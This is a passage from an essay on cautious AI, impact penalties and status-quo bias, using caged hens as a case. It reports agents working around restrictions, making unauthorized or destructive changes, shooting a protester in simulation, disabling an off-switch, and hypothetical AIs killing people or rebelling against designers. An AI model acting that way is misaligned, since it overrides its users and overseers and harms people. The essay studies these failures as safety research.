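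Nobody designed the lives of wild animals. Many species produce far more young than can survive, and natural selection favors traits that help animals reproduce, whether or not those traits make their lives pleasant. So p could be low for wild animals too. Inference from the state of the world can't help with lives that people haven't shaped, and an inaction baseline leaves wild animals as they are, even if they are starving.

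But a large intervention in an ecosystem could easily make things worse, so the −100 row may apply. Anima International describes animal ethicists as ranging from divided to "downright clueless" on questions such as how far to intervene in nature. Caution about large interventions is therefore much easier to defend for wild animals than for caged hens, but it is a poor reason to neglect small ones. For example, an autonomous car that changes its route slightly to avoid running over animals poses little risk to an ecosystem.

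The bet is harder to apply to possible digital minds because there is little settled practice to preserve. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, thinks that neither the basis of moral standing nor a way to detect it in an AI will be settled within 20 years, and that even a century is optimistic. If no digital minds exist yet, preserving the status quo means not creating any. If a new mind would fare well, at +10, with probability p and badly, at −40, otherwise, creating it is better than not creating it only if p exceeds 0.8. Caution here protects the minds that might be harmed, and it is consistent with Schwitzgebel's long-held policy of avoiding making AI systems whose moral standing is unclear.

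That protection disappears if people create such systems anyway and their treatment becomes the status quo. The excluded being could then be the cautious AI itself, which would preserve its own servitude along with other existing arrangements. Schwitzgebel discusses Klara, a robot in a Kazuo Ishiguro novel, who wants nothing more than to serve the child she belongs to. He argues that any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression. A reliably safe and aligned AI could not do this, so he thinks nobody should build one with humanlike moral standing.

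His case depends largely on the intuition that self-respect is good in itself. He concedes that a classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and suffering, would probably approve of a world full of delighted servants. He also allows an exception if a safe, humanlike AI were the only way to save humanity.

### A catastrophe nobody has identified

People already debate the treatment of hens, but Williams argues that our society is probably also committing some serious wrong that it hasn't recognized. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility.

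He first argues from history that our society is very unlikely to be the first to get everything right. Almost every earlier society accepted practices that we now consider terrible, and many of the people involved sincerely thought they were doing right. Each generation can see how much its values have improved without seeing how much they still have to improve. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people.

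He then lists possible mistakes. We might be wrong about which beings count, what harms them, how to punish crime, or how much we owe to the poor or to future generations. Suppose we are 95% confident that each of 15 practices is not catastrophically wrong. If the risks are independent, the probability that all 15 are acceptable is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so a catastrophe is more likely than not. The independence assumption matters. If all 15 judgments stood or fell together, the probability of a catastrophe would be only 5%. If no two of the practices could be catastrophic together, the probabilities would add up to 75%. Williams thinks that many of the possible mistakes do exclude one another, since we can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

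The historical argument is less precise, because later societies have learned from earlier ones and may be better at spotting mistakes. As Williams recognizes, someone who denies that there are objective moral truths could reject both arguments. But if a whole society can be sincerely wrong, it is difficult to see why ours would be exempt.

This weakens the premise that the present state holds much of what matters, but it doesn't show that an AI should start changing things. Suppose each of the 15 practices is worth +10 if acceptable and −40 if not, and abandoning it is worth 0. At 95% confidence that a practice is acceptable, keeping it is worth 7.5 on average. Keeping each practice is therefore the better choice, even though a cautious AI that keeps all 15 would, more likely than not, be preserving a catastrophe.

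In this example, finding out which practices are wrong would save 40 points for each wrong practice. There are 0.75 wrong practices on average, so the knowledge is worth 30 points. Williams therefore recommends faster intellectual progress in both ethics and the sciences. To protect dolphins, for instance, people may need to learn that killing self-aware beings is wrong, that dolphins are self-aware, that certain nets kill them, and how to feed people without those nets.

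He considers and rejects the alternative of having as little impact on the world as possible. People who avoided all activities with lasting effects might commit fewer wrongs like murder or slavery. But they would fail in any duty to make the world better and learn nothing that could improve their behavior, so their children would be as ignorant as they were.

### Causing harm and allowing it

A defender of cautious AI could reply that causing harm is worse than allowing it, a principle many philosophers accept under the name "the doctrine of doing and allowing". For example, an AI didn't put caged animals in their cages, but if it opened the cages and something went wrong, it would have caused the resulting harm.

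The principle can lower the threshold. Suppose that harm done counts k times as much as harm allowed. In the original bet, change harms beings who fare well by taking away 10 points, while holding still allows beings who fare badly to stay 40 points below zero. Holding still is then better if

10kp > 40(1 − p), or p > 4/(4 + k)

With k at 2 the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and with k at 4 it falls to 0.5. For the threshold to fall below the 10% credence for hens in battery cages, k would have to be more than 36. Few people who think that causing harm is worse than allowing it would set k that high.

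The AI also probably does more than allow the caging, since it latches the doors, collects the eggs and orders new hens. It can't excuse its part by pointing out that another system would do the same work. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) describes an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. It seems right for the trader to refuse, even though the dictator will buy the weapons from a competitor.

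Their main argument raises a deeper problem for the doctrine. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different person is born, who affects other conceptions in turn. Over the centuries, the trip will lead to some fatal accidents and prevent others, and the driver has no reason to expect more of one than the other.

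If harm and benefit counted equally, these effects would cancel out on average. But under the doctrine, harms that the driver causes count for more than harms that would have happened anyway. The driver gets no matching credit for benefits, since the argument also assumes that bringing about a benefit is no better than letting it happen. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes the result as a significant moral downside with no upside. MacAskill and Mogensen compare ordinary life to being paid $1 for each shake of a box of enchanted dice, where some rolls save a life and others kill someone. Most people would refuse to shake the box, and by the same reasoning they should try to do as little as possible with their lives.

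The conclusion is absurd, as MacAskill and Mogensen intend, and they take it as a reason to doubt that someone can accept all the principles in their ordinary form. Impact penalties have a similar problem in chaotic environments, where even a short walk can count as an enormous change. In both cases, the agent is responsible for everything it changes but not for what it leaves alone.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply to the suggestion that unforeseeable effects don't count by arguing that it is hard to say where the unforeseeable begins. Suppose we ignored every outcome below some fixed probability, and pressing a button had slightly less than that probability of killing one person. If we then learned that it had the same probability of killing a million people instead, we would surely have to reconsider.

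Unruh (2023) offers a more promising reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. On this view, the reason against causing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it only when the action increases someone's risk, as judged beforehand. As far as anyone can tell, the distant effects of a trip to the supermarket are as likely to save any particular person as to kill them, so the stronger reason doesn't apply. This resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves.

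In the barn case, this removes the general presumption in favor of doing nothing. The unpredictable effects of opening the cages no longer count specially against opening them. The AI would still have to weigh the foreseeable harms of opening them, such as injuries when loose hens peck one another, against the foreseeable harms of keeping them latched for another year. It can't do that without representing how the hens fare.

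In the published version of *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen instead suggest accepting a very demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long-term future. That would require large, deliberate efforts to change the world, which is almost the opposite of preserving the status quo.

### When an AI takes harm too seriously

D'Alessandro shows in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that the doctrine becomes more dangerous when a powerful AI follows it strictly. Deontological moral theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results. Moderate versions usually hold that the reasons against harming others are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them.

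Suppose a typical life contains 60 points of good and 40 of bad. Creating it looks worthwhile if both count equally. If harms count twice as much, the bad rises to 80 and outweighs the good, so creating the life is wrong. An AI that weighs harms this way might conclude that people should stop having children. It might try to persuade them, and a highly persuasive AI might succeed.

If the AI expected people to use it to help create enormous numbers of new beings, it might see that as its own future wrongdoing and take more drastic action now to prevent it. D'Alessandro compares the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive with the 10²³ or more who might exist if humanity settled space. An AI that wanted only to minimize the wrongs it would ever commit could decide to kill or disable the people alive now. Most people would doubt a moral theory that led them to this conclusion, but an AI might not.

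For the hens, the same principle counts against the status quo. The farm can continue only if someone keeps breeding new hens, and bringing a hen into a cage is hard to justify if harms weigh much more than benefits. An aversion to causing harm would therefore favor letting the flock die out, and for people, it could favor human extinction.

One might add absolute safety rules to prevent this, but almost every act has some small chance of causing serious harm, so a rule that forbids any such chance would stop the AI from acting. D'Alessandro points out that a rule that instead forbids acts above a certain level of risk doesn't help the AI choose the least bad act when every option is forbidden.

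### Growth and safety

The argument for caution is stronger if change would expand existing harms. An AI that cuts the cost of eggs could lead to many more caged hens. The advocacy group Animal Ethics warns in *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* (2026) that technological optimization could multiply the number of animals harmed in industries that already involve billions. It also raises the possibility that people will take animal farming to other planets. These are predictions, but the first is quite plausible, since lower costs usually lead to more production.

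In the bet's terms, growth is the −100 case, so a limit on change would be good for the hens even if they are miserable now. But this again depends on the baseline. Suppose a country's flock is already growing by 7% a year, so that it will nearly double in ten years. An inaction baseline includes all the growth that would happen without the AI. The whole increase would count as a change only if the baseline were fixed at today's flock, and that baseline also gives the AI a reason to recapture every hen that escapes.

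Another defense is that preventing disaster should come before acting morally. D'Alessandro gives four reasons to put safety first when the two conflict:

- People can usually reverse a safety measure, whereas they can't reverse human extinction.
- What is morally best may not be best overall, because people also have other reasons for acting.
- There may be no objective moral truths, but people clearly have reasons of self-interest to protect humanity's future.
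- People may owe humanity a special loyalty. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thought that we would be right to resist them.

These are strong reasons not to let an AI remake the world according to a moral theory, but much weaker reasons to keep hens in cages. D'Alessandro gives safety priority only where there is a serious risk of catastrophic harm, and moving hens from cages to a barn with open doors poses no such risk. A penalty on every large change would apply to both changes, so it blocks far more than the argument supports. The appeal to loyalty explains why humans might favor themselves, but it does not show that the hens are unharmed.

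The point about reversibility is only partly right here. People can remove an impact penalty next year, but by then many of the hens now in the barn may be dead. Future hens could still benefit, but only if someone actually removes the penalty.

### When the AI does the work

A cautious AI in one barn slows reform only there, but if AI systems carry out much of a society's work, their caution could make existing practices much harder to change anywhere. Writers on AI call this value lock-in, meaning that the values of one period become hard to revise later.

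Part of the problem comes from the baseline. In the invented barn, the feeders kept running when the AI did nothing. But if AI systems ran the farms, trucks and power stations, doing nothing would be a disaster, so designers would have to define the baseline as carrying on as usual. The AI would then be penalized whenever it tried something better, but not for continuing the present practice.

Inferring preferences from the state of the world could create a feedback loop that makes this worse. Suppose the AI latches the doors on the farmer's behalf for ten more evenings, and then a newer AI takes over the barn. If the newer AI assumes that the farmer did all the latching, it will have 20 evenings of evidence instead of ten. The probability it assigns to her wanting the hens caged rises from 99.8% to more than 99.999%, although she has done nothing new and may even have changed her mind. The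 same could happen with any practice that AI systems maintain and later systems treat as evidence of what people want.

A society that hands over its work to AI also loses some of the people who might object. A worker in a barn sees the hens and can refuse to continue or tell others about them. If nobody works there, the public may never learn how the hens live, and waiting loses the value that comes from learning in the meantime. Animal Ethics adds that human generations replace one another, while AI systems can be copied and run for long periods with much the same purposes. Values that exclude animals could therefore last for decades or even centuries.

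This could happen, but how likely it is depends on whether people keep updating their AI systems. People replace software far more often than they rewrite constitutions, and a new model can have different values from the last. The danger is greater if people stop making these decisions themselves. Anima International expects AI systems to eventually make most decisions about animals, since they will be better at it than humans. Shaping the values these systems learn before then could be the last chance to influence how animals fare.

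Advocates for the animals could also lock in mistakes. Anima International is 98% confident that an AI should treat nonhuman animals as sentient, but only 85% confident that it should aim to reduce suffering and increase happiness. If something else, such as autonomy, turns out to matter more, an AI fixed on happiness could waste an enormous amount of value. So being able to correct an AI's values later matters to both sides of the dispute about hens.

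Williams regards this kind of flexibility as urgent because we don't know which of our practices is the terrible one. A society can lose it without intending to. Many American towns are so spread out that people can get around only by car, and giving up private cars would mean rebuilding the towns almost completely. Ending animal farming would require retraining about half a million meat-processing workers in the United States alone, which only a society with resources to spare could do quickly.

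Williams's example of what not to do is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to stop the slave states from seceding. If enough states had ratified it, the federal government would have lost the power to abolish slavery, and a later amendment could not have restored that power. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they should have recognized that they might be wrong. The members of Congress knew they were voting to make a practice permanent, but a society that installs cautious AI systems could make the caging of farm animals permanent without anyone deciding to do so.

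## Do current AI agents show this caution, and whom does it protect?

How firmly AI systems could entrench existing practices depends partly on how cautious they are today. Many current AI agents are language models with tools that let them edit files, send messages and run other software. Their developers usually train them to match a written description of how they should behave, and seldom use an explicit impact penalty.

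### The written norms

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct that the company Anthropic wants from its model, Claude. Anthropic uses the text directly in training, including to produce artificial training data and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

Askell and colleagues mostly prefer judgment to rules, because situations often arise that a rule's writers didn't foresee. They also worry that a model can learn unintended lessons from a rule. If Claude always had to recommend professional help when someone discussed their feelings, even when that didn't serve the person, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A blunt rule against changing things could similarly teach a model to avoid blame rather than damage.

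Claude's constitution includes advice on staying within a request. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content rewritten. But the constitution also says that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'", and it treats too much caution as a risk just as real as harm. A side-effect penalty with an inaction baseline, by contrast, assigns no penalty to doing nothing.

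Anthropic wants humanity to avoid irrecoverable mistakes with AI, and it asks Claude to consider, among other factors, how reversible a harm would be. Claude's closest counterpart to the status quo safeguard is a very strong default toward conventional, expected behavior. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it discusses ethics, but if a conclusion seriously conflicts with widely shared values, Claude should suspect its own reasoning. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when it is confident that it is right, because training is far from perfect and a model could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views.

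This scheme covers animals, at least on paper. Askell and colleagues distinguish those whose instructions Claude should give weight to from those whose interests should count, and a hen can have interests even though she can't give instructions. The constitution includes the welfare of nonhuman moral patients among the values at stake in Claude's decisions, but it leaves Claude to judge how much a hen counts.

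OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which covers its GPT models. OpenAI (2025) described controlling side effects as one way to limit the damage when a model understands a task but makes mistakes carrying it out. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

When OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, it introduced five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the principle of controlling and communicating side effects has moved from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, where they can. He regrets the change, although according to an AI model he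 consulted, it made no practical difference. Under another rule, still at the root level, GPT should treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

The revised Spec also makes following relevant social norms a default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as including attention to the circumstances of "those affected", which could cover hens. But two of the five values refer specifically to humans, and the social norms are those of people, many of whom buy eggs from caged hens.

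### When conduct differs from the text

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may fall short of the constitution's ideals, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic described such a gap in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A written commitment to caution is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do when a restriction blocks its task.

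### What agents leave behind

Tests of agents often score only whether the agent finished its task, which misses damage along the way. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave agents 150 coding tasks and also checked the state the agents left behind. In one example, the user wants a script that appends a source file to another file without adding the same text again when run twice. An agent can achieve this by emptying the source file after copying it. The merged file is then correct, but the user has lost the contents of the original file, which nobody asked the agent to change.

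Each task has one automatic test for whether the agent completed it and another for whether the agent caused a particular harm. Four leading models completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm. The share of tasks that a model completed while causing the harm ranged from 51% for GPT-5.6-Sol to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen and colleagues used AI models to make small changes to existing tasks, such as making instructions vaguer or giving the agent more discretion, until a weaker agent both finished the task and caused harm. They then chose the benchmark tasks from those cases, so the harm rates don't apply to ordinary work. If one ordinary task in 50 resembled the benchmark tasks and the rest were harmless, an average harm rate of 58% would mean harm in about 1.2% of all tasks. The results do show that stronger models also cause harm in many of the tasks where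 a weaker one did. But each test checks only for a harm that a model or person specified in advance, so it can't detect damage that nobody thought of.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers defined which changes the user had authorized, then replayed the agent's changes and counted any that were unauthorized. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on an internal ticket. Overall, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the user's goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

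The models made unauthorized changes most often on ambiguous requests, such as one to forward Alice's email when Alice had sent two with the same subject. They had instructions to ask a question in such cases, but 38.8% of the time they made a change without asking. On the other tasks, the rate of unauthorized changes was 8.4%. Agents can also repeat an authorized change, and if that change is a payment, the user may pay twice. According to earlier work surveyed in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, leading agents repeated a change in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

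Sometimes the cautious choice is to leave finished work alone. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on tasks in which the work was already correct but was falsely blamed for a later problem. The agents could see evidence supporting the work but couldn't check the fact that would have settled the matter. The worst-affected model damaged correct work in about 60% of runs, and stronger models often did damage after finding the supporting evidence. In one of the 365 tasks, an agent deleted a certificate setting even though it had realized that this would cut off secure access to a website and it had no replacement. The researchers measured the harm by replaying 60 connections to the site, all of which fail without the setting.

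An automatic check in the software around the models reduced this harm by 74%, but it relied on signals from the benchmark. Every run also starts from a state the researchers have verified, so an agent that changed nothing would do no harm. The test can therefore show whether an agent preserves a good status quo, but it includes no bad ones for the agent to recognize.

Agents may also fail to notice that an action removes an option, the kind of loss that relative reachability is designed to measure. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) presents 60 small puzzles in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time to change something, but whatever it has read stays true. In one puzzle, a dance can happen only if a dragon head gets onto a van. If the agent sees a photo of the head still on its stand, it can no longer go back and load the head. Looking at the photo first lowers the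 chance of success from 100% to 30%.

Claude Haiku 5.5 read such records in 28% of episodes, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%, although all three played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences. When every record carried a reminder that reading it could make some changes impossible, the rates fell to 3%, 6% and 1%. These models can work out which options an action would remove, but they do so reliably only when reminded each time, and such reminders are rare in a real office or barn.

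Results like these don't give a general ranking of how cautious models are. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four safety tests and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They also describe how an agent can lose its caution during use. When the record of a long session no longer fits in the model's memory, the software summarizes it, and the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting".

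### Whom the caution covers

The damage in these tests is mostly to files, calendars and online services that people rely on. In the office test, an agent crosses the boundary only if it does something the user has not authorized. If a farmer tells an agent to order 5,000 more caged hens and it orders exactly 5,000, it has made no unauthorized change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* acknowledges that it measures authorization, not the resulting harm. An agent could therefore get a perfect score while harming many excluded beings.

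Current agents do not always protect even people. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put models in control of a simulated delivery robot. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance, then carried on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. This scene is harder to judge, because doing nothing leaves the worker to be beaten. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

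Research on how AI treats animals has looked mainly at what models write. *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (Kanepajs, Basu and colleagues, 2025) used 4,350 questions, of which 1,850 came from the titles of Reddit posts and 2,500 were made by combining 50 kinds of animals with 50 situations. Some of the situations were practical ones in which an animal might be harmed, and others concerned how much to pay to prevent harm. Language models judged whether each answer was likely to increase or decrease harm to animals, and the researchers corrected for the judges' tendency to favor their own answers. The results differed significantly between models and between kinds of animals, so how well an animal fares may depend on its species and on which model someone uses.

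*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found that the models it tested reliably recognized statements that discriminate against animals because of their species, but rarely condemned them. In longer pieces of writing, the models often made harm to farmed animals seem normal or justified, but refused to do the same for other animals. We would expect this from models that have learned conventional attitudes, since many people who would be horrified by a caged dog eat eggs from caged hens.

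Neither study shows how an agent would treat animals in its care. A model that writes sympathetically about hens might still keep them caged when its task is to cut costs, just as a model trained to be cautious may work around a restriction.

### Is a conventional default neutral?

If a café owner asks an agent to order eggs as cheaply as possible, and it buys eggs from caged hens without comment, it has behaved conventionally but given the hens' welfare no weight. Following convention is also a moral choice, because it affects the hens just as an unconventional choice would. In a slave society, an AI with a strong default toward conventional behavior would have helped run the plantations. A developer who trains a widely used model to follow convention makes this moral choice on an enormous scale.

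But this doesn't mean an AI should act on its own moral views. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants, or what a future society should choose. Such a model would replace people's judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". If a company trained its model to promote a contested view about animals, a few employees could influence millions of people who had no say. The view could also be wrong, and the model would then repeat the mistake everywhere it was used.

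Sibarium (2026), in *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'*, reports a stronger version of this position. Nina Panickssery, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks that AI companies should help users do "whatever they'd want" and not impose objective values, which in her view don't exist. But if no values are objective, then the value of satisfying users isn't objective either, and someone still has to choose it. The position is more convincing as a claim that users should make moral decisions for themselves, but its defenders then have to explain why the user's wishes should settle what happens to a hen, who isn't a user.

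Much of the dispute depends on which decisions belong to the user. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect people's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". That right plainly doesn't cover harming another person, but the two sides disagree about whether it covers a farmer's treatment of her hens. The law generally treats the hens as her property, and convention largely agrees, so an AI that defaults to convention would treat that decision as hers.

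The case against imposing a contested view is strongest when an agent acts on it without telling the user, for example by buying more expensive eggs. It is much weaker when the agent tells the café owner how the hens live and leaves the decision to them. OpenAI's Spec allows GPT to raise consequences that a user may have overlooked, as long as it doesn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself. But an agent that has learned to treat the hens' lives as unimportant is unlikely to raise them.

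## Can an AI stay cautious without preserving existing harm?

An AI that is cautious about changing the status quo would keep the barn's hens in their cages, but the same caution would discourage it from putting twice as many in each cage. A good change to this caution would let the AI open the cages while still discouraging it from crowding them.

### Counting only losses

An impact penalty can exclude any change that makes the AI better able to pursue its auxiliary goals. Suppose the barn's AI has three such goals: clean cages, many hens in cages, and something unrelated. Opening the cages makes them much easier to clean but slightly harder to fill, because the AI would first have to round up the hens.

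| Action | Clean cages | Hens in cages | Unrelated goal | Penalty for any change | Penalty for losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the cages | 14 | 9.8 | 6 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Scrap the cages | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Counting only losses almost removes the penalty for opening the cages. Scrapping the cages still incurs the full penalty, because the AI could never again achieve a goal that involves them. So this fix allows a trial of open cages but obstructs a permanent end to caging, even if everyone wants that. It also does little to protect individual hens. If the AI could buy a new flock within a day, killing the present one would carry only a small penalty, because the goal counts hens without distinguishing between them.

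The AI also gets no reason to help the caged animals. It will open or close their cages depending on which saves more labor.

The main new risk is that the AI will resist shutdown, which Turner and colleagues penalized gains to prevent. Krakovna and colleagues found that this risk also depends on the baseline. When relative reachability and attainable utility counted only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch with the inaction baseline. It left the switch alone with the starting-state baseline, probably because disabling it was irreversible.

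Designers might handle shutdown separately. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that an agent of a different design is corrigible (accepts correction) in a broad range of worlds that meet certain conditions. An impact penalty would change what such an agent maximizes, so the combination would need its own proof. Turner and colleagues also want an agent that accepts shutdown to have no incentive to shut itself down.

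### Asking before changing anything

An AI could instead treat every unfamiliar change as forbidden until a person allows it. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those nobody has told it about. It leaves the unknown features alone unless the user gives permission.

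In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some of these also require moving one of two boxes. Asking about everything would be tedious, so the robot asks only about features that would be changed by a plan that could turn out to be best, depending on the user's answers. A third box and another door are not part of any such plan, so the robot never asks about them.

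If the robot may ask only once, about a limited number of features, it has to choose them carefully. Suppose it already knows a safe route that takes 20 minutes. The carpet route would take 8, the route through the door and past a moved box 10, and the route through the door alone 14. The robot may ask about two features. For each pair, it imagines the answers that would make it most regret not having asked about a different pair:

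| Features in the question | Worst case | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Carpet off limits, door and box allowed | 4 |
| Carpet and box | Carpet off limits, door and box allowed | 10 |
| Door and box | Carpet allowed, door off limits | 12 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door because this question, called the minimax-regret query, makes the largest possible loss as small as it can be. Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds this query without checking every combination. They tested the algorithm in 1,500 trials on a grid with ten randomly placed carpets. A simpler method, which built up the question greedily, did about as well for short questions but worse when the robot had many relevant features to choose from. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers cases where the robot knows no safe plan at all.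 The robot then asks as few questions as it can, on average, to find one or prove that none exists.

In the barn, the AI would ask about opening the cage doors only if that helped it produce cheap eggs. Otherwise, the doors would be like the third box, and the AI would not mention them. The AI also never asks whether it may keep caging the hens, since that changes nothing. If it does ask to open the doors, the farmer answers, and she might allow it on condition that the hens are back in their cages by evening. Zhang and colleagues discuss this kind of permission for doors.

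She might also say yes to crowding, which would remove the protection that caution had given, as with the mower that asks its owner about hedgehogs.

The AI could also ask someone who speaks for the hens, such as a welfare inspector. If it needs permission from both the farmer and the inspector, the inspector can block crowding and the farmer can block release. This protects the hens from new harms but preserves existing ones. To end the caging, the inspector would need the power to authorize release over the farmer's objection, and people would have to grant that power before the AI asked.

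### Considering what others can do

Reachability and attainable utility measure the AI's own abilities. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, measure the effect on others instead. When the AI finishes its task in state s, it receives an extra reward:

extra reward = γ × α × F(s)

F(s) summarizes how well others can expect to do from that state, γ is the standard discount for later rewards, and α is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much others' outcomes count. The AI can use the average or the worst case across others' possible interests. A third version discourages only harm and gives no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start.

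The researchers tested the averaging version in a simulated kitchen that one cook uses after another. They compared it with an AI that ignored others and with one that imagined doing the next cook's task itself. Each cell gives the extra steps for the AI, then for the next cook:

| Situation | Ignores others | Imagines itself as the next cook | Considers the actual next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open fridge spoils the food | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
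| The next cook has a peanut allergy | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| The next cook can't easily reach the top shelf | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The allergy case shows why an AI's own future abilities are a poor substitute for other people's. An AI without allergies that considers only itself wipes down the kitchen, while one that considers the allergic cook also disinfects it. But the researchers had told the AI about the allergy, and in these experiments it knew, or nearly knew, what the others needed.

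A little consideration can spare others a large loss while barely reducing an agent's own reward. In an earlier version of *Be Considerate* (2021), two agents need the same key. If the first leaves with it, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. If it returns the key, they score −25 and −33. The first agent loses 1 point and the second gains 90, so returning the key is worthwhile at any caring coefficient above 1/90. Too much consideration can be wasteful, however. In the 2022 tests, an agent with a high coefficient carried extra materials for the next agent, which lowered the agents' average reward.

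An AI may need a much higher coefficient before it accommodates those who are hardest to accommodate. In another of the 2022 tests, the AI chose where to leave the key to a mail room that five other agents might want to use. With a coefficient of 1, it left the key in the nearest room, which only two of them could enter. At 5, it chose a room open to four. It didn't walk to the common area, the only place all five could reach, until the coefficient was 25.

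Hens would be harder to accommodate than any of these agents. Suppose the farmer's situation is worth 10 with caged hens and 2 with loose ones, while the flock's is worth −40 caged and 0 loose. If the farmer and the flock count equally, and the AI's own task doesn't affect the choice, the versions disagree:

| What the AI considers | Hens stay caged | AI releases the hens | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
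| Average of farmer and flock | −15 | 1 | Release |
| Whoever is worst off | −40 | 0 | Release |
| Average, with no credit for improvements | −15 | −19 | Keep caged |
| Farmer only | 10 | 2 | Keep caged |

Under the version that discourages only harm, the AI keeps the hens caged even though it gives their welfare as much weight as the farmer's. It compares the hens' welfare with the starting state, in which they are already caged, so freeing them does not count as a benefit, while the farmer's loss still counts as a harm. Giving weight to previously excluded beings is therefore not enough if the AI measures their welfare against a baseline that is already bad for them.

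A similar problem arises if the AI protects abilities instead of welfare. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines harmful side effects by how they affect other agents' agency, roughly their capacity to act for themselves. A caged hen has very little agency to lose, so preserving what she can do now would mean preserving her ability to eat, drink and lay eggs in a cage.

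The first version of "Be Considerate" used "others" broadly enough to cover waterways and the climate. The 2022 version focuses mainly on humans, and Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, write of "other (human) agents". The 2022 paper does include an animal, a deer that might eat the vegetables in a garden. The AI could give the deer's plans a negative weight and build a fence. The mathematics can therefore include animals, but it also allows an AI to treat them as a nuisance.

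Even with the hens on the list, someone has to estimate their interests and compare them with the farmer's. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales and that a wrong estimate could lead the AI to do harm. The earlier version suggests learning what others value by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but crowdsourcing would mean asking people about hens, and many people have never been inside a barn. The AI may also have a reason never to finish its task, because its effects on others count only at the end. The researchers prove that this can't happen if every step carries a penalty and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

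### Cautious action, free advice

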